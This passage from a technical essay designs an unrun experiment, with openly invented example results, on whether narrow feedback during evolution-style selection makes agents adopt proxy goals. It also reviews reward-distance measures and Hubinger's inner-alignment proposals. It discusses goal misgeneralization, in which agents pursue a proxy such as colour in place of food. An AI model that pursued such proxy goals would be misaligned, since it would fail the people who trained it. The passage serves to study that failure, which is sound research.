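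The objective can also change by accident if agents are scored only on their final performance in one condition and on their whole course of learning in the other. Grimmer compares the first kind of scoring to a final exam and the second to regular assignments. The gradient condition has to use the same kind as the selection condition.

Even a complete gradient may contain little usable information, because calculating it involves multiplying together the effects of successive steps. If each step magnifies a small difference by 10%, the difference grows about 14,000-fold after 100 steps and 190 million-fold after 200. In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) found that the variance of gradients grew exponentially for a simulated walking robot, and for some settings of a network that trains other networks. ES can be less noisy in such cases because it uses only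 the final scores, which stay within a limited range. The gradient condition could then have lower bandwidth than the ES condition, even though it was meant to have more.

Finally, a gradient follows the slope at one point, while ES and mutating populations sample a neighbourhood. Zhang and colleagues found a way to vary the amount of feedback without switching between these methods. They added random noise to the exact gradient until the noisy gradient's correlation with the exact one matched that of ES. When the noise was about 25 times as large as the gradient, the correlation was 4% and the learning curve was almost identical to that of ES with 10,000 copies.

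| Correlation with the exact gradient | Noise relative to the gradient | Accuracy after 40,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 25 times as large | 98.39% |
| 20% | 4.9 times as large | 98.99% |
| 100% | None | 99.11% |

If the gradient's entries are roughly independent and normally distributed, each noisy update carries about 3,800 bits of information on them at a 4% correlation with the exact gradient, and about 96,000 bits at 20%. That 25-fold increase raised accuracy by only 0.6 points. The noisy gradient matched ES for small perturbations on an easy task, but might not where long lifetimes make the exact gradient unstable.

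### Retuning the size of mutations

The best size for a perturbation is a compromise between noise and curvature, so experimenters have to retune it for each condition. In Dailey and colleagues' model, the best size is

σ* = (2 · noise variance / T)^(1/4)

where T is the total squared curvature over all the parameters. Genome length therefore matters as well as noise. A genome with 16 times as many equally curved parameters needs perturbations half as large.

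Suppose that in a low-noise condition with the best σ, noise and curvature each add half as much variance to the scores as the slope does, and the experimenter then raises the noise variance 16-fold. The table gives the fraction of useful movement that remains.

| Perturbation size | Quiet condition | Noisy condition | Apparent loss from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best size for the quiet condition, used in both | 0.71 | 0.32 | 54% |
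| Best size for the noisy condition, used in both | 0.57 | 0.45 | 21% |
| Best size for each condition | 0.71 | 0.45 | 37% |

The same noise appears to remove anywhere from a fifth to a half of the signal, depending on an arbitrary choice. Retuning σ recovers some of that signal, but the remaining loss is due to the noise.

Step size needs the same treatment. In the same model, the best step is proportional to population size and to the fraction of the signal that survives, as long as steps stay fairly short, so a step that suits 100 copies would be too small for 400. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020), which used ES to train a network that trains other networks, found that the best outer-loop learning rate was very sensitive and changed with the length of training, so experimenters should tune it on runs as long as the real ones. In a population that passes on its mutations,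 mutation size affects both the differences between agents and the speed of change, so the formula for σ* is only a starting point.

Retuning the outer loop to use larger mutations also favours goals that survive mutation. If noisy runs use larger mutations and produce different goals, the experimenter needs low-noise runs with equally large mutations to tell whether the noise or the mutation size caused the difference.

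Shuffling scores among a random fraction *q* of the agents avoids part of this problem. For ES with a reasonably large population, it reduces the useful movement to about 1 − *q* of its previous value at any perturbation size, so the best σ stays the same, though the step size still needs retuning. Shuffling half the scores weakens the signal as much as adding noise with three times the variance of the real differences.

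Shuffling every score gives a control with no selection. Kanagawa and Doya simulated a related baseline, in which reward weights changed only by mutation. The weights first stayed near zero and then spread to the corners of the allowed range, partly because the program cut off values beyond ±10. A large reward weight alone is therefore not evidence of selection.

### Which settings isolate bandwidth best

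| Setting | Effect on feedback bandwidth | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Larger population | More bits, less drift | More exploration and computing |
| Smaller fraction reproducing | Higher ceiling on bits, but more drift | Faster early progress, less variety |
| Noise added to scores | Fewer usable bits | Slower progress, larger best mutation size |
| Shuffled scores | Fewer usable bits | Slower progress |
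| Fewer trials per agent | Fewer usable bits | Less computing, fewer chances to expose a proxy |
| Ranks or pass/fail | Usually fewer bits | Rewards for big wins or for reliability |
| Separate trait scores | More bits, if the optimizer can use them | Survival of specialists, choice of traits |
| Longer genome | Fewer bits per parameter | More precise goals, richer goals or both |
| Gradients through a lifetime | Better credit assignment, if the gradients are stable | Search method, and often how far ahead the outer loop looks |
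| Noise added to exact gradients | Less accurate updates | Slower progress |

For an outer loop based on selection, the cleanest way to vary bandwidth is to shuffle scores, and the next cleanest is to add noise and retune the mutations. Both methods weaken the link between performance and reproduction without changing the number of agents, the supply of mutations, the possible goals or the computing per generation. Population size is a useful second thing to vary because it also tests drift, provided that the fraction reproducing stays fixed.

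Shuffling can only narrow the loop. If there is a stable gradient through the lifetime, the best way to study wider feedback is to start with it and add noise in stages. An experimenter can then compare the noisiest stage with an ES run whose updates are equally accurate. If the two produce different goals, the search method affects goals independently of bandwidth.

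## A worked experiment on bandwidth and proxy goals

This experiment is an illustration that nobody has run, and its example results are invented. It starts with the foragers of Kanagawa and Doya, gives them more things to care about, and varies how much information the outer loop gets from each generation.

### The foragers and their worlds

Each agent lives on four small islands in turn, spending 5,000 steps on each island. An island is a grid scattered with food and inedible objects. The agent lays an egg whenever it has eaten enough, and its fitness is the number of eggs it lays.

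Objects on each island vary in five properties. The scents, colours and so on differ between islands, so there are 20 features in all.

| Property | In training worlds | In test worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Scent, noticeable only up close | Marks food | Marks food |
| Colour, visible from far away | Marks food on 98% of islands, inedible objects on 2% | Marks inedible objects |
| Shape, visible only up close | Same as colour | Same as colour |
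| Spines | Cost energy to touch | Cost energy to touch |
| Pattern | Unrelated to food | Unrelated to food |

The genome is a list of 20 reward weights, one per feature. When an agent touches an object, its reward is the sum of the weights for that object's features. The agent starts on each island with a random network and learns from these rewards. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* gives every agent its own network with 64 hidden units, which should be large enough for a grid. Because the network restarts on each island, an island's five weights affect only the eggs laid there.

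Agents live alone, so the experimenter can set the population size directly. Isolation also gives evolving rewards a fixed target, which Abrantes and colleagues note they lack when agents affect one another's fitness. The program passes on only reward weights, whereas surviving agents in *Habitats* keep their trained policies in later generations.

### The outer loop and its 36 conditions

Every generation has the same number of agents. For each newborn and each island, the program draws a parent and copies that parent's five weights for the island, with small mutations. The expected number of newborns that receive a given agent's weights is

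1 + 0.3 · Z

where Z is the agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. An agent one standard deviation above average passes its weights to 1.3 newborns on average. The factor of 0.3 is the same throughout, so selection on the score is equally strong in every condition.

The experimenter varies three settings:

- **Population size:** 50, 200, 800 or 3,200 agents.
- **Noise:** the program shuffles the scores of none, half or three-quarters of the agents.
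- **Kind of score:** a pass/fail verdict on whether the agent laid more eggs than the median, the total number of eggs, or a separate count for each island. The program uses a separate count only to draw parents for that island's weights.

Together these make 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 conditions. With 20 random seeds each, there are 720 runs.

If each run lasts 300 generations, all 720 runs would take about 35,000 hours on one graphics processor at the speed of Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, or about two weeks on 100 processors. A grid world should run faster than their simulated physics.

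With 2% of islands misleading, the population size below which drift outweighs selection falls within the experiment's range. Suppose lifetime egg totals have a standard deviation of 20% of the average, and an agent that pursues colour loses 80% of its eggs on a misleading island. If it pursues colour on only one of its four islands, its expected loss is 0.02 × 0.8 / 4, or 0.4% of its total. That is 0.02 standard deviations, so under selection on unshuffled totals its disadvantage is 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006. Multiplying this disadvantage by each population size gives 0.3, 1.2, 4.8 and 19. Drift should therefore often preserve the colour goal in the smallest population, while selection should nearly always remove it from the largest, given enough time.

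A few extra runs should set the share of misleading islands to 0% and 20%. At 0%, eggs carry no information about whether an agent wants food or colour, so any apparent effect of bandwidth would have to come from something else, such as which features evolve first.

Twenty seeds are needed because runs may settle into distinct outcomes, as Kanagawa and Doya's five did. If 40% of runs in some condition end with a proxy goal, the chance that none of 20 runs does so is 0.004%. Averages are still fairly rough with 20 runs. If the share of eggs lost in test worlds varies between runs with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the experiment can reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more between two conditions.

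A control repeats all 36 conditions without lifetime learning. The 20 inherited numbers become attractions, and a fixed rule moves the agent towards the most attractive object it can perceive. The genome length and the worlds are unchanged, but the outer loop now sets behaviour directly. These runs need little compute because there are no networks to train.

### Measuring how far the goals have diverged

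One measure compares an agent's evolved reward weights with the weights that best predict eggs. To find the best predictive weights, the experimenter gives agents random weights and puts them in worlds where the five properties occur independently. A regression then estimates how many eggs each property adds or subtracts. Training worlds are unsuitable for this because scent, colour and shape nearly always appear on the same objects there.

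The straight-line distance between two lists of weights can be badly misleading, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, explain. Doubling every weight moves the list a long way but leaves every preference unchanged. Reversing the signs of very small weights hardly moves the list, yet it reverses every preference. They cite a proof that two reward functions rank all possible policies identically if and only if they differ by some combination of three changes:

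- **Scaling:** multiplying all rewards by the same positive number.
- **Potential shaping:** adding γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′. Φ assigns a value to each state, and γ is the discount on future rewards. An agent that gets a bonus for approaching food pays it back when it moves away.
- **Redistribution:** moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's expected reward.

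*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) proposed a distance called EPIC that ignores scaling and shaping. It puts both reward functions into a standard form, finds their correlation ρ across possible moves, and calculates

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The result is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that their own measures, which also ignore redistribution, set both upper and lower bounds on how much an agent can lose by optimizing one reward instead of the other, and that EPIC sets neither under their definition of loss. Their measures require knowing how the world responds to actions, but this information is available in a simulation.

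The distance also depends on which worlds the experimenter uses. Suppose one agent gets a reward of 1 for touching scented objects and another gets the same reward for touching coloured ones. On an ordinary training island these are the same objects, so the rewards are identical and the distance is 0. In a test world they are different objects. If 10% of moves there touch scented objects and another 10% touch coloured ones, the correlation is −0.11 and the distance, leaving out the shaping step, is 0.75. The experimenter should therefore report the distance in both kinds of world.

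Even a large distance in test worlds need not be a mistake, because a reward can also help an agent learn. Sorg, Singh and Lewis develop this point in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. Rewarding colour, which is visible from far away, could help a young forager find its first meal. The weights that produce the most eggs may therefore differ from those that best predict eggs.

For these reasons, the main measure should be the fitness that agents lose in test worlds:

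test loss = 1 − (eggs laid by agents evolved in training worlds) / (eggs laid by agents evolved in test worlds)

The experimenter counts both groups' eggs in test worlds, and both groups evolved with the same population size, noise and kind of score. If the first group averages 18 eggs and the second 36, the test loss is 50%. Five comparison runs per condition would require a quarter more compute.

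Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a similar quantity, regret, which compares an agent with the best possible policy. By their method, an agent that always seeks colour would lose about β × C of the achievable score, where β is the fraction of test worlds that are misleading and C is the fraction of the score that colour-seeking loses in those worlds. Here β is 1 and C is 0.8, so the agent would lose 80%. A loss of 50% would suggest mixed goals, such as colour on some islands and scent on others.

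The ratio doesn't show how well the agents forage. Suppose agents in a narrow-feedback condition lay 10 eggs, against 14 for the comparison group. The test loss is only 29%, but both groups forage badly. The experimenter should therefore also report the egg counts and how many coloured inedible objects each agent touches. An agent that pursues colour will touch many more of these objects than an agent with random weights, while one that is simply incompetent will not.

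The main test uses newborn agents, which learn from scratch in the test worlds. A second test moves trained agents into those worlds and stops their learning. If an inherited reward for colour is the problem, both groups should fail. If only the trained agents fail, the inherited rewards were adequate and the agents had learned a habit that no longer worked.

### When to compare the populations

Noisier populations improve more slowly, so the result can depend on when the experimenter measures them. Suppose feedback bandwidth affects only speed. Populations first develop a preference for colour, because it is an easy guide to food, and then slowly lose it as selection on misleading islands penalizes it. A wide-feedback population of 800 with no shuffling has a test loss of 60% after 150 generations, 40% after 300 and 20% after 600. A narrow-feedback population of 200, with half its scores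 shuffled, takes twice as many generations to reach each stage.

| What the experimenter holds equal | Generations, wide | Generations, narrow | Test loss, wide | Test loss, narrow | Apparent effect of narrow feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generations | 300 | 300 | 40% | 60% | More proxy goals |
| Computing | 300 | 1,200 | 40% | 20% | Fewer proxy goals |
| Fitness in training worlds | 300 | 600 | 40% | 40% | No change |

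The same two populations appear to support all three predictions. Each comparison is valid but answers a different question. Comparing the populations at equal computing matters to someone choosing a training method on a fixed budget. Comparing them at equal generations shows the total effect of narrower feedback, including its effect on speed. Comparing them at equal training fitness shows whether narrower feedback changes agents' goals apart from leaving them less well trained, which is the main question in the dispute over the evolution analogy.

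Matching on training fitness also has a drawback. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a proxy goal can survive when training stops short of the best score by more than the proxy could lose on the misleading cases. Two populations with the same training fitness are equally far from the best score, so matching them removes this way for narrow feedback to preserve proxy goals. If narrow feedback makes no difference at equal fitness but a large one at equal generations, it probably leaves proxies in place by slowing optimization.

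Some narrow-feedback populations may never catch up with wide-feedback ones, because drift keeps adding errors as fast as selection removes them. The experimenter could then match them only with an early stage of a wide-feedback population, which might differ from them in other ways.

The safest approach is to save each population every ten generations and plot test loss against training fitness. Training fitness should come from extra lives with unshuffled scores, because the experimenter would otherwise tend to pick generations that scored well by luck. Running the half-shuffled conditions twice as long and the three-quarters-shuffled ones four times as long would more than double the total compute.

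### Reaching the same number of bits in different ways

Even when the conditions are well matched, a difference between them might come from a particular setting rather than from bandwidth. The key check is to reach the same estimated number of bits in different ways.

The estimate uses the bound from Hledík and colleagues. For weak selection, a population gains at most about N · V/(2 ln 2) bits per generation, where V is the variance in expected offspring due to heritable differences. Applied to each island's weights separately and added up, this gives

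bits per generation ≈ 0.065 · N · Σ *r*²

where *r* is the correlation between an island's weights' real effect on eggs and the score used to choose their parents. The 0.065 is 0.3²/(2 ln 2). To estimate *r*, the experimenter gives a sample of genomes two lives each and measures how well the egg counts agree.

Suppose half the variance in eggs is heritable and each island contributes equally. With total scores and no shuffling, *r*² is 1/8 for each island, so a population of 800 gets about 26 bits. Separate counts raise *r*² to 1/2, which gives four times as many bits. A pass/fail verdict gives 64% as many bits as the total score. Shuffling half the scores cuts the bits to a quarter, and shuffling three-quarters cuts them to a sixteenth.

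Five of the 36 conditions come to 26 bits. The table gives speeds in standard deviations of the heritable differences on one island.

| Population | Score | Scores shuffled | Useful movement per generation | Smallest error selection can remove, relative to the last row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Separate counts | None | 0.21 | 4 |
| 800 | Total | None | 0.11 | 2 |
| 800 | Separate counts | Half | 0.11 | 2 |
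| 3,200 | Total | Half | 0.05 | 1 |
| 3,200 | Separate counts | Three-quarters | 0.05 | 1 |

In all five conditions, useful movement in each generation is about three times as large as random movement. But the smallest population improves four times as fast as the largest and retains errors four times as big, because noise slows improvement and larger populations drift less.

Another six conditions come to about 6.5 bits, and five more to about 1.6. If test losses are similar within each of these groups but differ between them, bandwidth is the best explanation. If losses depend on population size within a group, even at equal training fitness, errors left by drift are a more likely cause than the number of bits. If test losses differ between the two populations of 800 at 26 bits, the kind of score itself matters, since those two conditions match in bits, speed and drift.

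The control without learning needs a separate bandwidth estimate, because fixed behaviour removes the luck of early exploration and so more of the variation in eggs will be heritable. If the heritable share rises from 50% to 80%, shuffling 21% of the scores would reduce the bits to the level of the learning agents.

The simpler method of counting the reward weights that selection keeps in place can overstate the information selection has supplied when those weights interact. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) shows this problem for genes, using a model in which changing any site alters the effects of all the others. In that model, a genome with 5 million sites, each with four possible letters, stops improving after only about 17 helpful mutations. Any further single change would be harmful, so selection preserves every site. Counting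 two bits per site gives 10 million bits, even though nearly the whole sequence is still random. Reward weights interact too, because a forager that already seeks colour gains little in training worlds from also seeking scent.

The bound gives only a ceiling on how much information a population gains in a generation. Hledík and colleagues suggest finding a floor on how much it has accumulated by comparing the distribution of a simple trait with and without selection. Here the trait could be egg count, and control runs that shuffle every score would show how it varies without selection. The KL divergence between the two distributions is a floor because it cannot exceed the information in the genomes. It would be hard to measure for well-adapted populations, since twenty bits corresponds to an egg count that only about one unselected genome in a million would reach.

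### Results that would favour each prediction

The strongest support for the prediction that narrower feedback produces more proxy goals would be test loss that rises as the number of bits falls, at equal training fitness and however the bits are reduced. The agents would also have to remain competent and touch more coloured objects. The opposite trend would support the prediction of fewer proxy goals, but the argument for that prediction is mostly about faulty scores, and these runs use a correct one. A fairer test of it would repeat the widest and narrowest conditions with a score that also counts infertile eggs, which agents could lay by eating a particular kind of pebble.

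If test loss stayed high and flat as the estimated bits varied several thousand-fold, that would count against the critics' claim that narrow feedback caused evolution's proxy goals. A loss near zero throughout would show only that the worlds were too easy. The runs with 0% and 20% misleading islands show whether the worlds can produce both high and low losses.

The comparison with agents that don't learn tests Pope's other explanation, indirect control. If learning agents pursued colour at every bandwidth and agents with fixed behaviour did not, indirect control would be the better explanation. If both kinds pursued it about equally, Yudkowsky's version of the argument would fit best. A mixed result is quite likely, such as narrow feedback increasing proxy goals only in agents that learn.

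### Hubinger's earlier proposal

Before the CoinRun experiments, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a demonstration of the same kind of failure, which he called inner alignment failure. An agent would train on small mazes with a green arrow at the end, then be tested on a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. It might fail to navigate at all, go to the end as intended, or skilfully go to the arrow, and only the last would be an inner alignment failure.

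Hubinger wanted an environment with many natural proxies that the experimenter could list and test. He also wanted an architecture capable of internal search, so that the agent would have an objective that could go wrong. One reader doubted that search was necessary, since simple learned habits can also carry over to new situations. Langosco and colleagues later produced such failures with ordinary reinforcement learning agents.

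One clear example is enough for that proposal, which tests whether the failure can happen. The island experiment needs many runs and a numerical measure because it tests how the amount of failure changes with feedback. Hubinger's companion list, *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, comes closer to this. It suggests varying a model's capacity and built-in biases to see whether its proxies change, but those are properties of the learner, and the island experiment keeps them fixed.

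Hubinger also warned that a demonstration could be trivial. If an experimenter makes two rewards identical in training, it is no surprise when an agent pursues the wrong one. The island experiment is open to this criticism because its designer chose how often colour misleads. A proxy goal would therefore mean little by itself, and it would be more informative to see whether proxy goals become more common when only the feedback changes.

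The islands can also test Hubinger's hypothesis that models will favour proxies that are easy to pursue and simple to specify in terms of their inputs. Colour and shape predict food equally well, but colour is easier to pursue because agents see it from far away. If he is right, colour should acquire larger weights than shape. Narrow feedback might widen that gap, since a large early benefit is more likely than a small one to show up in a rough score.

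### From small worlds to large models

The experimenter chose the worlds and could make the test loss almost any figure, so a loss of 50% on the islands would not mean that a language model trained with similarly narrow feedback would fail half the time. The pattern of losses is more likely to carry over, especially whether they depend on bits, on population size or on indirect control, though even this pattern could change with scale.

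One reason is the number of parameters. With 20 parameters and 200 copies, the ratio of random to useful movement is about 0.3, whereas the same formula gave about 15,000 for Dailey and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model. That model improved despite so much random movement, so drift that corrupts a forager's tastes might not affect a language model's goals, or might affect them in ways that 20 weights can't reproduce.

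Language models also start with a lot of knowledge. The foragers can only value properties that the experimenter has listed, while a model trained on text already has concepts that could serve as goals, including some close to what its developers want. A few bits of feedback might be enough to select one of these, but they might equally select a proxy that nobody thought to test. A null result on the islands is therefore weak evidence that narrow feedback is harmless in large models.

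The most useful next step would be to repeat the treatment on a language model. The experimenter could use GRPO to train the model on multiple-choice questions, 98% of which have A as the correct answer, and reward correct answers. Shuffling the rewards among none, half or three-quarters of the responses to each question would narrow the feedback without changing the optimizer, the model or the questions. The experimenter could then test the models on questions whose correct answer is never A, comparing them at equal training accuracy, as with the foragers.

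Hubinger's later work moved in this direction. In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), he describes deliberately producing examples of failure in AI models to test whether safety measures work. Small worlds are better for finding which setting causes an effect, because researchers can do hundreds of runs in them. Experiments on language models could then test whether the same setting matters there, with far fewer conditions.
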